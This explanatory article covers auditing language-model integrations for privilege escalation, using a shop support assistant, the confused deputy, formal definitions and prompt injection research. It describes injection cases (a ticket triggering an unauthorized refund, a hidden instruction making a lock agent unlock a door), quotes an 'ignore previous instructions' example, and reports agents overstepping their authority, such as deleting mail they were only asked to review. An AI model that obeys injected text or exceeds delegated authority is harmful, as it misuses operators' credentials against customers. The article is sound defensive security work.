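# Security by Design for AI Systems: Auditing Language Model Integrations for Privilege Escalation

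## What a language model integration is and where its authority comes from

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in response to the text it receives. A language model integration is software that feeds text to such a model and uses the output to answer people or to act on other systems. Organisations now run integrations that read mail, query databases and move money. This exposes them to an old security problem, privilege escalation, in which a person or program causes an action it has no right to take. Anyone who can write text that the model reads may be able to cause such an action. Security by design means that a system's builders decide who may do what, and enforce it, before any attack occurs, and an audit is one way to check whether they have done so.

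Suppose an online shop has 40,000 customer accounts and a support assistant that reads customers' tickets. The assistant's language model can request four tools, which are functions in the shop's software: look up an order, read an account, issue a refund, and send an email. This setup is ordinary. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* gives account lookups and refunds for lost orders as examples of what a developer might connect to a model.

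### One ticket from start to finish

A customer writes that order 5512 arrived with a cracked lid and asks for her £18 back. The shop's software then assembles an input, which is one long text. It begins with instructions from the operator (the organisation that runs the integration, here the shop) to be polite, follow the returns policy and refund damaged goods. Text descriptions of the four tools come next, followed by the ticket, word for word. The software may also add a few paragraphs of the returns policy by retrieval, which means searching a document store for passages relevant to the ticket and pasting the best matches into the input.

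The model outputs either a reply for the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the surrounding software to run a named function with given arguments. Here it outputs a call to look up order 5512. This output alone does not access the shop's database. The software reads the call and runs the matching function, which logs in to the database with a stored password and fetches the record, which lists one £18 casserole dish delivered on Tuesday. The software adds the record to the input and sends the full text back to the model. The model then outputs a call to refund £18. The software forwards the refund to the payment company with the shop's payment key and adds the confirmation to the input. Next, the model outputs a call to email the customer, and then plain text with no call, which ends the loop.

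Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the same cycle for its Claude models. The application sends a request with a list of tools, runs any calls the model returns, and sends a new request with the earlier messages and the results. It repeats this as long as the model's responses contain calls for it to run. When the model chooses a series of tool calls in this way, each informed by the results of earlier ones, the integration is an agent, and the support assistant is a simple example.

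The model chose the order number by copying 5512 from the ticket, and it could as easily have copied a number that belonged to somebody else. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that the application already knows. Under that advice, if an earlier step has fixed the order, the refund function should take no order number, and the developer's code should supply it. OpenAI presents this as a way to reduce the model's work, but it also matters for security because the code, rather than the model, then determines which order is refunded.

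The model's input now contains text from both the shop and the customer. Untrusted content is any text in that input that someone outside the operator's control could have written or altered. This includes the ticket. It also includes a delivery note that the customer typed at checkout months ago, even though the note arrives from the shop's own database inside an order record.

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. It can happen because instructions and data reach the model as one run of text. The injection is indirect when the text arrives in a document, a message or a tool result. The programmer Simon Willison gives the example of a user who asks a French translation service to ignore its previous instructions and tell a poem like a pirate. The model will probably tell the poem instead of translating the request. Willison notes that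 this does no real damage, but that the danger grows as developers build more powerful systems on top of the models.

### Where the rights sit

The payment company received a request carrying the shop's key, recognised the key and paid out £18. It had no contact with the model. Anthropic says, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives a tool's description and whatever result the application returns, but not the tool's code, so the payment key stays out of the model's input unless a developer puts it there.

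The assistant's authority is everything it can in fact do with the credentials and connections it holds. If the shop switches to a competing model and changes nothing else, that authority stays the same, because the assistant can still read all 40,000 accounts and refund any amount. If the shop instead keeps the model but swaps the payment key for one that the payment company caps at £100 per order, the assistant's authority shrinks, because no ticket can get it to refund more than that on an order with the new key. The model selects among the actions that the credentials and code make possible. That selection matters because it is exactly what an attacker tries to influence, but it doesn't give the assistant any new rights.

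Some arrangements make the source of authority harder to see. Anthropic runs certain tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, where the loop may run several times before the customer's application receives anything. The authority then sits partly with the provider, and an auditor who reads only the shop's code will miss that part. The source is even harder to trace when agents can run commands on a computer. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article for software developers, warns against ever storing production credentials in a file, because attackers can easily get a language model to read files. Once a key has entered the input, the model can copy it into an email, and whoever opens the email can use the key and the rights attached to it.

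Security agencies do speak of agents as having privileges, but they describe an agentic system as the model together with its tools, data sources and memory. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom say that the privileges an organisation assigns to an agent directly determine the risk the agent can introduce. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, an operator grants broad access at start-up to a system that sorts support tickets and retrieves account information. Without anyone writing a misleading ticket, an attacker takes over a third-party scheduling component and from there reaches account management and eventually refunds.

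### Principals, credentials and the shop's rules

A principal is a person, program or organisation to which a system assigns rights and attributes actions. The customer, each member of staff and the assistant's service account are all principals. A service account is an account that belongs to a program, and the assistant uses its service account to log in to the customer database. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that developers build every agent as a distinct principal with unique keys or certificates. How to do this well remains unsettled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper on the subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), and is still collecting comments.

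Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides what that principal may do. One of NIST's definitions of authentication covers the identity of "a user, process, or device", which suits a program that logs in to a database unattended. The definitions in NIST's *Glossary* of digital identity fit such a program less well, since they concern a subscriber who proves control of something like a password or a security device.

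The shop's website authenticated the customer when she signed in to write her ticket, and the database authenticated the service account. Unless the shop's code passes her identity along, the request to the database doesn't identify her, and the database applies its only rule for the service account, which allows it to read everything. Both logins worked correctly, but neither limits the assistant to her account.

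Engineers mostly use "credential" to mean what a principal presents to authenticate, such as a password, key or certificate. (NIST's *Glossary* reserves the term for the record that binds an identity to such a thing.) An access token is a credential that one server issues and another accepts as proof that the holder may do certain things, usually for a limited time. A trust boundary is a line in a system where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The ticket form is one such boundary, and the point where the model's output enters the shop's code is another. The second is easy to overlook because the shop chose the model, but the output may reflect anything the customer wrote.

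The table sets the shop's rules for people beside the reach of the assistant's credentials.

| Tool | What the shop's rules allow | What the assistant's credentials allow |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | A customer may see only their own orders | Service account: any order |
| Read an account | A customer may see only their own account | Service account: all 40,000 accounts |
| Issue a refund | A member of staff may refund at most £100 per order; a customer may only ask | Payment key: any amount |
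| Send an email | Replies go to the customer who wrote the ticket | Mail login: any address |

In every row, the credentials allow more than the rules do. Only the code between the model's output and the credential could enforce the rules, and in the shop as first built, that code checks only that the tool exists and that the arguments have the right form. The rules for refunds and accounts appear in the operator's instructions, as text for the model to read.

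### Tools that other people wrote

The shop wrote its four tools itself, but many organisations also connect tools written by others, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to data and functions. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the custom connection that each new data source had required. In July 2026, its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of their main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

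An MCP server is a program that offers tools under the standard. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the application gathers the tools of all connected servers into one registry for the model, intercepts each tool call, routes it to the right server and returns the result. This loop is the same as the shop's, except that the tools' code and descriptions may now come from an unknown third party. A server can also change its list of tools while it is running, so an inventory of them can go out of date.

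The protocol leaves many decisions about rights to whoever deploys it. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification made authorisation optional and directed servers that communicate with the application as local processes to take their credentials from the environment, in practice from settings on that machine. Where a server does require authorisation, the current Model Context Protocol (2026) specification has an authorisation server, which may be a separate system, issue access tokens. The July release also put the requested tool's name in the header of each web request, so that a gateway (a checkpoint on the network) can allow or refuse a call without opening the message. A gateway that reads only the header can block the refund tool altogether, but it cannot distinguish a refund of £18 from one of £1,800, because the amount is in the body.

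### What an audit is

An audit of these systems is a structured examination of a particular deployment against stated criteria, with evidence for each finding. The deployment is the specific combination of model, instructions, tools, credentials and code that the shop runs. A criterion might be that no ticket can cause a refund above £100 on one order. The auditor would look up what the payment key permits, read the code that controls its use, try a refund of £101 in a test copy of the system, and keep a record that somebody else could check.

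A model evaluation measures how a model behaves on a set of test tasks, usually outside any one organisation's systems. It could show how often the model requests an oversized refund in a simulated shop, but a real shop would learn nothing from it about its own payment key. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners caution that many existing methods for evaluating agent security may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real deployment conditions.

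In a penetration test, skilled people try to break in and report how they did it. A tester who gets a £500 refund out of the assistant has proved that a weakness exists, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the assistant is secure, because the tester may have run out of time. A compliance review compares an organisation's controls and paperwork with a law, a standard or a contract. Reviewers might check whether the shop has a written refund policy and whether a manager reviewed access rights this year. The shop could pass with a payment key that can refund any amount, provided that the standard has no requirement about keys.

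These kinds of work overlap in practice. An auditor can use the results of a penetration test as evidence, and a compliance standard can supply some of the criteria. The meaning of "audit" also varies. When the five countries' agencies write about auditing agents, they mostly mean continuously inspecting a running system's logs, both by hand and with automated analysis. They also recommend penetration tests, red team exercises (in which people play the attacker) and third-party reviews of privileged architectures. Inspecting the logs can show that the assistant refunded £500 last night, but not that the payment key would have allowed £5,000, because nobody has yet requested that amount.

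## What counts as privilege escalation

The criterion "no privilege escalation" is harder to apply than one such as "no ticket can cause a refund above £100", because researchers who study language model agents use the term "privilege escalation" in conflicting ways.

### The older senses

Software testers had a fairly settled definition of privilege escalation long before language models. OWASP's *Testing for Privilege escalation (OTG-AUTHZ-003)*, a page in a software security foundation's guide to testing web applications, describes it as a user getting access to more resources or functions than they are normally allowed, when the application should have prevented it. Escalation is vertical when the user reaches something reserved for more privileged accounts. In one of the guide's tests, the tester changes a hidden field that names the user's profile to "SysAdmin" and checks whether the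 site then treats them as an administrator. Escalation is horizontal when the user reaches something that belongs to another account of the same rank, such as another bank customer's information. At the shop, a customer who issues herself a refund has escalated vertically, and one who reads a neighbour's account has escalated horizontally.

Two components can also combine rights that neither holds alone. *Towards Taming Privilege-Escalation Attacks on Android* (Bugiel, Davi and colleagues, 2012) calls this collusion. Its example is Soundcomber, an attack that uses one phone app with permission to record audio and monitor calls and another with permission to use the internet. Together they capture a credit card number spoken during a call and send it to an attacker. Each app stays within its own permissions, but the phone's owner never approved the combination. Bugiel and colleagues distinguish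 collusion from the confused deputy attack, in which a malicious app gets a harmless but more privileged app to act for it, but they count both as privilege escalation.

All of these senses involve comparing what happened with the rights somebody had granted, but one of the two formal definitions for language model agents omits that comparison.

### Two definitions for agents

Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from the task. Let $q$ be the user's request and $T_q$ the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it, where an action is a tool call or a message to another agent, together with its arguments. Let $A_i$ be the set of all actions that the system's agents generate at step $i$. In this slightly condensed notation, privilege escalation has occurred if

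$$A_i \not\subseteq T_q \quad \text{for some step } i$$

Privilege escalation occurs when, at any step, an agent produces an action that the request did not need. An action includes the tool's arguments, so a call to the correct tool can still be an escalation. In one of the paper's smart-home attacks, the owner asks the assistant to let in her daughter, whose ID is in a recent message. An attacker's text in that message substitutes another ID, and the assistant calls the correct tool with that ID.

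Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, start from rights. They write $R$ for the set of permitted pairs, so that $(s_1, s_2) \in R$ means that $s_1$ may access or influence $s_2$. When an agent's action accesses a resource $s_{target}$, they call it a confused deputy, and describe the agent as an intermediary for privilege escalation, if

$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad \text{but} \quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

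Privilege escalation occurs when an agent, acting on a user's command, accesses a resource that the agent is allowed to access but the user isn't. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database, though the employee can't.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a similar definition, illustrated by a compiler that overwrote a billing file, and improves on the one above in two ways. It defines a privilege as an object paired with a right over it, so reading an account and changing it are separate privileges. It also requires that the deputy act because of the request.

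### Six cases at the shop

The table applies both formulas, read literally, to six things the support assistant might do. Assume that staff may read any customer's account.

| What happens | Outside the minimal set? | User lacks a right the agent has? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a neighbour's account and gets it | No | Yes |
| A member of staff asks for a summary of a ticket. The ticket contains an instruction to refund £80, and the assistant pays | Yes | No |
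| A customer asks where her parcel is. The assistant also opens her account, which it didn't need | Yes | No |
| The assistant writes something the shop forbids but calls no tool | No | No |
| Working for a member of staff, the assistant reads one customer's account and emails details from it to another customer | Yes | No |
| A member of staff orders a £90 refund on a food mixer that the customer plainly wore out | No | No |

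The top row is a serious problem for the minimal-set definition. The customer asks to see the neighbour's account, and fulfilling that request requires reading the account, so the action belongs to $T_q$. Ji and colleagues certainly mean to cover malicious users, who appear on their list of attackers. The formula doesn't require $q$ to be a legitimate request, and any such condition would have to mention what the customer has a right to see. Those rights, rather than the minimal set, would then determine what counts as escalation.

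The formula misses the injected refund because the member of staff may refund up to £100, so she and the assistant both have the right to pay out £80. Siu and colleagues classify the case separately as an indirect prompt injection, which they define as an instruction from an unauthenticated source that leads to an action that doesn't serve the user's objective. But the rights comparison itself uses the wrong person's rights, and an auditor would find the mismatch by comparing the refund with the rights of the customer who wrote the ticket.

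$R$ also cannot record limits on amounts, because it holds only pairs. It can record that a member of staff may use the payment system, but not that she may refund at most £100 on one order. To capture this limit, an auditor would have to treat "refund up to £100 on one order" as the privilege.

In the case of the leaked email, staff may read one customer's account and write to the other, so each access passes the rights comparison. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls this semantic privilege escalation, a sequence of individually authorised calls whose combined effect exceeds the intended scope. It resembles collusion, except that a single agent holds both permissions. Siu and colleagues cover it with a separate condition, data isolation, which requires $R$ to permit the flow of data from its source to its destination. They concede that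 their framework misses some combinations. For example, an agent may have good reason to copy a sensitive file into a shared folder and, later, good reason to open that folder to everybody. Each step serves the task, but the second exposes the file because the first left it in the folder.

The forbidden text is a failure of the model's conduct, and perhaps a bad one, but it gives nobody access to anything they had no right to. That changes if the text contains data. A reply that quotes a neighbour's address discloses it even if the model calls no tool. Ji and colleagues' formula doesn't cover this because it doesn't count replies to the user as actions. Both formulas give the sensible answer for the mixer, since a £100 refund limit also permits mistaken refunds of up to that amount.

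The table omits an equally important case. The customer with the cracked casserole dish had no right to issue refunds, but the assistant could, and it paid her £18. This isn't privilege escalation, because the shop's returns policy lets people with damaged goods get their money back. A literal comparison of rights would make the assistant a confused deputy, and a bank teller too. It is more useful to consider what a customer may bring about by asking, which is often more than she may do herself.

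### Who knows the minimal set?

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that $T_q$ is "oracle-defined", meaning that the definition assumes an all-knowing judge, and that people often don't know the set in advance. The set may also not be unique. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around minimal sets of tools. When two equally small sets would satisfy a request, it chooses the one that touches fewer kinds of personal data. Two trained annotators following a written policy of strict literal interpretation still disagreed about the minimal set for 22 of 240 requests, or 9.2%. That is good agreement, but each request came with only six tools, and a shop's tickets are messier than the benchmark's requests.

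The other objection is that the definition counts harmless detours as escalation. In *OverAct*, people judged 340 of the tool calls that went beyond the minimal set, and found 71.2% unwanted, 17.0% neutral and 11.8% wanted. The unwanted share was 93.3% when the request was precise, with no calls wanted, and 63.9% when it was vague. These results weaken the objection, but an unwanted action may still be one that the person was entitled to cause. The customer who asked about her parcel may dislike the assistant opening her account, even though it found nothing there that she couldn't have looked up herself.

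*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) offers a narrower test for this kind of overreach. An agent's choice of tool is over-privileged if a tool with lower privileges would also be sufficient and hasn't yet been ruled out. Applying the test still requires someone to rank the tools and decide which are sufficient, but not to specify one perfect course of action. If the shop had a tool that returned only a delivery date, opening the whole account to find that date would be over-privileged.

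### What SEAGENT assumes and what it blocks

Ji and colleagues built an access-control system, SEAGENT, to stop what they define as escalation. To find the routes an attack can take, they went through each kind of message that can reach an agent or leave it, and arrived at five:

- a malicious user writes the injection into the request;
- an attacker plants it in something that a tool returns;
- an attacker plants it in the document store used for retrieval;
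- one agent sends instructions to another that has more rights;
- an unverified agent from a third party calls tools without authorisation.

In their demonstration combining the last two, a web search agent with hidden instructions asks a smart-lock agent to unlock the front door, and the lock agent calls its unlocking tool.

The analysis assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, which excludes tools with malicious descriptions and tools that don't do what they claim. Siu and colleagues describe one such tool, which takes an order, sends the goods to an attacker's address and returns a false confirmation. Ji and colleagues also assume that an agent working alone is trustworthy and that only third-party agents may carry hostile instructions. The analysis therefore doesn't cover a shop whose own instructions carelessly tell the assistant to give out any account details on request.

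The evidence is against the remaining assumption, that agents escalate only when an adversary's input prompts them. The assumption is also hard to reconcile with a definition that covers any unneeded action, whatever prompted it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Its opening example is an agent that deletes emails when the user asked it only to suggest which ones to delete. The test environment left the forbidden action technically possible in each task, on the principle that being able to delete a file is not permission to delete it. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under malicious injection.

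These figures don't show how often a deployed assistant oversteps, since the tasks reproduce situations known to lead agents to overstep. But the rate was at least 10.5% for every combination of model and settings. The assumption is a defensible way to limit a study of attacks, but an auditor can't adopt it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in programming assistants and classes it as a risk of authorisation rather than capability, since an agent can finish its task and still do damage through steps the user never sanctioned.

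SEAGENT uses mandatory access control, in which central rules determine whether each call is allowed and individual components cannot override them. Developers label every tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and how private and trustworthy its results are; agents and document stores get simpler labels. As the agent works, SEAGENT keeps a graph of where information has gone and checks it against the rules before each tool runs. One rule denies any call that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity after unfiltered content has arrived from an external tool. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead. SEAGENT uses these information-flow rules as a substitute for the definition and never computes $T_q$.

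With SEAGENT, the attack success rate for the whole system on AgentDojo, a benchmark of injection attacks, fell from 39.14% without a defence to zero. It also fell to zero in every category of a second benchmark, InjecAgent. In the category where attackers used poisoned documents to try to cause physical harm, attacks on the unprotected agent succeeded 80.00% of the time, and SEAGENT's rules intervened 78.82% of the time. It seems that the model issued the harmful calls about as often as before, and the rules stopped them.

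SEAGENT disrupted legitimate work only slightly in some tests but more in others. In one set of ordinary tasks it wrongly blocked only two, both of which involved a Wikipedia lookup before recording health data or booking an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which is a strange remedy, since anyone can edit it. In another set, with SEAGENT's memory component switched on, correctness on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50.00%, although it rose on longer ones. The shop would immediately face the same labelling problem. If tickets arrived through a tool labelled external and unfiltered, the rule quoted above would block every refund, including the £18 one.

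Other limits are that the labels can't change while the system runs, that people must write the rules by hand, and that the evidence on attacks between agents is a case study. Ji and colleagues ran no benchmark for malicious users and relied on keeping each user's history separate. That separation stops one customer's text from affecting another's session, but it doesn't stop a customer from asking for her neighbour's account when the service account can read all 40,000.

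### A message's standing is not a right of access

Much writing on agents ranks the sources of instructions. The *Systematic Survey* calls this ranking a principal hierarchy and gives the usual order as developer, operator, user and environment, which includes whatever tools return. If instructions conflict, the higher source prevails. The survey attributes nearly all attacks through tools to agents inverting this order by treating a tool's output as if it had authority.

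The instruction hierarchy determines which text the model should follow, but not what the author of that text may access. If a customer asks for her neighbour's account, her message ranks as a user's request and conflicts with nothing unless the operator's instructions address such requests. A model that followed the hierarchy perfectly could still give her the account. Conversely, the delivery note she typed at checkout doesn't count as an instruction, even though she is allowed to see the order it belongs to.

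Even careful work can confuse authentication with authorisation. Siu and colleagues class the salary request as a violation of source authorisation, but their formal condition for that property requires only that the source be authenticated, so a signed-in employee meets it. The disclosure does violate their data isolation condition, because no permission allows salary data to flow to that employee.

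### A definition an auditor can apply

Papers use terms differently, so a label can't settle whether a case counts as privilege escalation. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), for instance, lists the confused deputy and "prompt-injection privilege escalation" as separate threats. There, the confused deputy is an agent that misuses its legitimate authority because of injected text, and the escalation is an agent going beyond the permissions its task requires. Bugiel and colleagues would call the confused deputy a kind of escalation, and Siu and colleagues don't require injected text for a case to count as a confused deputy.

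For an audit, it is enough to define privilege escalation as an integration carrying out an action that the principal who caused it was not authorized to bring about.

The action includes its arguments, its recipient and any data it discloses. A chain of calls is judged by its combined effect. If the payment company rejects a £500 refund, no escalation has occurred, though the auditor would still want to know why the request reached the company.

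The principal who caused an action is the one whose words called for it, who may not be the one who started the assistant. In a test, the auditor can identify that principal by changing one text at a time. If the £80 refund no longer happens when the sentence is cut from the ticket, but still happens when the member of staff asks for a translation instead of a summary, the customer caused it. Each version needs several runs because the model's output varies. The cause is harder to establish after a real incident, and Siu and colleagues regard tracing an action to the input that prompted it as an open research problem. If nobody's words called for the action, the assistant itself is the principal, and it has only the rights that the operator and the user delegated for the task, even if its credentials allow more.

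The rights come from the operator's written rules on what each principal may bring about through the assistant. Under such rules, the neighbour's account, the injected refund and the leaked email are all escalation, but the £18 for the cracked dish is not. Opening the parcel customer's own account isn't escalation either if the shop lets the assistant read the account of whoever wrote the ticket, though the auditor can report it as unnecessary access. If the assistant had opened a neighbour's account to see whether the parcel had gone there, that would be escalation even without an attacker. Sometimes the rules won't cover a case, such as whether staff may have the assistant read accounts unrelated to any open ticket. The auditor can't guess what the shop would have wanted, so they report the missing rule as a separate finding.

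## The confused deputy and prompt injection

When the assistant opens a neighbour's account for a customer, the sign-in page and the database have both worked correctly. The fault is in how the program between them uses its rights. Programmers knew about this fault long before language models. The standard example involves a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run.

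### The compiler and the billing file

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also made the compiler write statistics on language feature use to a file in SYSX called STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory. SYSX also held BILL, the file containing the company's billing records.

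A user learned the name of the billing file and typed it in as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records. Neither the compiler nor the operating system had checked whether the user was allowed to write there.

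Hardy finds no fix inside the compiler. The compiler can't reject every file outside the user's own directory, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't reject everything in SYSX either, since someone with rights there might want output in it. A ban on BILL alone would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to extend it whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct until somebody granted the licence, and to foresee the problem, the engineers would have had to re-examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. The shop takes the same risk each time it gives the service account a new right.

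### Ambient authority and capabilities

The user lent the compiler the right to write the user's files, and the licence gave it the right to write in SYSX. Its programmers intended the first right for debugging output and the second for statistics, but the compiler had no way to specify which right applied when it asked to open a file. Such authority is ambient, meaning that it covers everything a program requests without the program having to specify which right it relies on. Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it acts for two parties and can't separate the authority it has from each.

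An access-control list, which is attached to a file and specifies who may use it and how, doesn't help. In UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a version of the case for students, the list for the billing file allows the compiler to write to it and forbids ordinary users from doing so. The list is accurate, but the operating system checks the compiler's permission instead of the user's, so the check succeeds.

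Tymshare first added a system call that let a program select one of its two authorities before opening a file. The request for BILL would fail if the compiler had selected the user's authority. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy favours using capabilities, which are references that each name an object and carry the right to use it. An everyday example is a file descriptor, the handle that an operating system gives a program for one open file. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file but no general right over SYSX. Instead of typing a name, the user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging output's destination. A user who can't write to the billing file would have no capability for writing to it, and so couldn't pass one to the compiler.

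The shop's order numbers work like Tymshare's file names. A customer can type any number, and the assistant can read that order with the service account's permissions. If the website instead gave the assistant a reference that worked only for the signed-in customer's orders, typing a neighbour's number would not give access to the neighbour's order.

In Hardy's example, though, the user could choose only the name of the file to which the compiler wrote debugging output. The author of a ticket may be able to influence which tools the assistant calls, in what order and with what arguments, so this case looks more like SQL injection.

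### What parameterised queries fix

SQL is a language programs use to send requests to databases. If the shop's order page builds each request by pasting the customer's input into a line of SQL, a customer can make the database run their own command by typing more SQL after an order number. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data to such attacks in the 2010s.

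Developers can remove the flaw with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a marked gap and sends the customer's text separately to fill it. The database treats that text only as a value to compare with order numbers, whatever characters it contains. As *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) points out, the database doesn't have to determine whether the customer's input is SQL.

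Prompt injection is similar enough to SQL injection that many security professionals treat them as the same problem. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), called that comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the distinction. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can put markers around a ticket, but the model processes those markers as more text, so they don't enforce a separation between instructions and data.

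Even if someone invented a separate channel for tickets, the shop would still want a ticket to affect what the assistant does. A ticket about a cracked dish should lead to a refund and one about a late parcel shouldn't, whereas the value in a parameterised query never has to change the command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, notes that people often want an agent to follow new instructions it comes across. It is hard to decide when that is safe.

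Parameterised queries also don't solve Hardy's problem. If the assistant looks up the neighbour's order with a correct parameterised query, the database returns it, because the service account is allowed to read every order.

### The NCSC's argument

David C's case for how to build these systems runs in four steps:

1. A language model doesn't enforce a boundary between instructions and data in its input.
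2. So anyone who writes part of the input may be able to steer the output.
3. So if software acts on that output, the worst case is that this person uses the connected tools directly.
4. So designers should limit what the tools can do, with ordinary code outside the model, and not rely on keeping malicious text out.

David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could fix its compiler by changing how programs refer to files. He argues that nobody can fix a model this way, so designers can only make the confusion rarer or less harmful.

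In the shop's original design, anyone who can send a ticket could, at worst, read all 40,000 accounts, refund any amount and email anybody from the shop's address. An auditor can establish this from the tools' code and the credentials, without running the model. This is a large practical advantage of the argument, if its steps hold.

### Whether training supplies the boundary

Training is the most direct challenge to the first step. Developers label each part of the input with a role, such as user or tool, and train the model to follow the instruction hierarchy. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini on tasks that each contain a high-ranking instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN. A second model writes a lower-ranking message meant to defeat that instruction, testing drafts on the model in training and revising them. A short program then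 checks whether the reply complied with the original instruction, and the result determines the reward. When human testers adapted their attacks as they went, the trained model followed the higher-ranking instruction 88.2% of the time, compared with 63.8% before this training.

Other models give the role much less weight. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 models with downloadable weights on conflicting instructions, keeping the wording fixed and changing only how the instructions were delivered. When two conflicting lines shared a message, the first one won between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. In the two Qwen families, an operator's line at the start lost most of its conflicts with later lines. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose training included a ranking of roles, the operator's line won most of the conflicts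 in which the model followed either line. The conflicts were ordinary disagreements, such as how to format a field name, so they don't measure resistance to attack. But they show that a shop can't assume its instructions will prevail because they are in the system message. At most 2.92% of the replies that took a side in a two-way conflict flagged or hedged it.

Prompt injection may work partly because of how models identify who is speaking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models rely largely on how the text sounds, even when its label gives a different source.

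Could better training close the gap completely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that it can't. A model converts trusted and untrusted text into the same kind of internal representation, which is a list of numbers. Suppose someone tries to tell from one such representation whether it came from trusted text, and that both sources are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

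$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap means some errors. Pant and colleagues add that a finite amount of training can't certify a model's behaviour on the endless ways of encoding the same message.

This supports the NCSC's first step, but less strongly than the word "theorem" suggests. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "refund" starts out with the same representation in the operator's instructions and in a ticket. But the choice of a tool depends on later representations, which take in the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume that these overlap rather than deriving it. The formula also sets no minimum error. At a distance of 0.99, the best guess would be wrong once in 200 times.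 The result therefore rules out a guarantee within the model, but a model could still resist nearly every attack. It also doesn't cover systems in which a mechanism outside the model decides whether a tool may run, which is where the NCSC wants the limits.

The first step still holds because it concerns enforcement, and even a strong trained tendency is not enforcement. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025), and Gavish (2026) says much the same for Google in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. Training does change the second step, since an outsider who could once steer the output easily may now manage it only occasionally.

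### The worst case and the ordinary one

Some evidence suggests that prompt injections seldom succeed, which may make a design based on the worst case look excessive. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that attackers mostly try to make ChatGPT pass secrets from a conversation to a third party, and that most of the attempts the company knows of fail because the model refuses. On the open web, injections are rare and often crude. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and found injected instructions on 11,700 pages, some of them meant only to protect a site's content or detect bots. In its tests, models complied at most 8% of the time. Google researchers found no particularly sophisticated attacks in their own scan, according to SecurityWeek, but malicious attempts rose by 32% between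 November 2025 and February 2026.

These findings concern how often attacks happen and succeed, while the NCSC's third step concerns what a successful attack could do. OpenAI agrees with the NCSC on that step, saying that a successful attack on its browser agent could hypothetically have an impact as broad as the user's own actions, including sending money and deleting files.

The web is also a poor guide to the shop's ordinary risk. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page usually doesn't know which systems will read it, whereas a fraudster who writes to the shop knows its assistant will read the ticket, sees the reply, and can try again. If each ticket had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 tickets would succeed is 87%. Some attacks succeed far more often than that 1%. One that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 worked in half of the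 tests.

"Direct access" overstates the danger in one respect, because a person who uses a tool directly sees what it returns, and an attacker working through the assistant may not. If the assistant could read accounts but only staff could see its output, a ticket might make it open a neighbour's account without the customer learning anything. The shop lacks this protection because its assistant can send email, but an auditor should check whether results can reach the attacker before reporting the full worst case.

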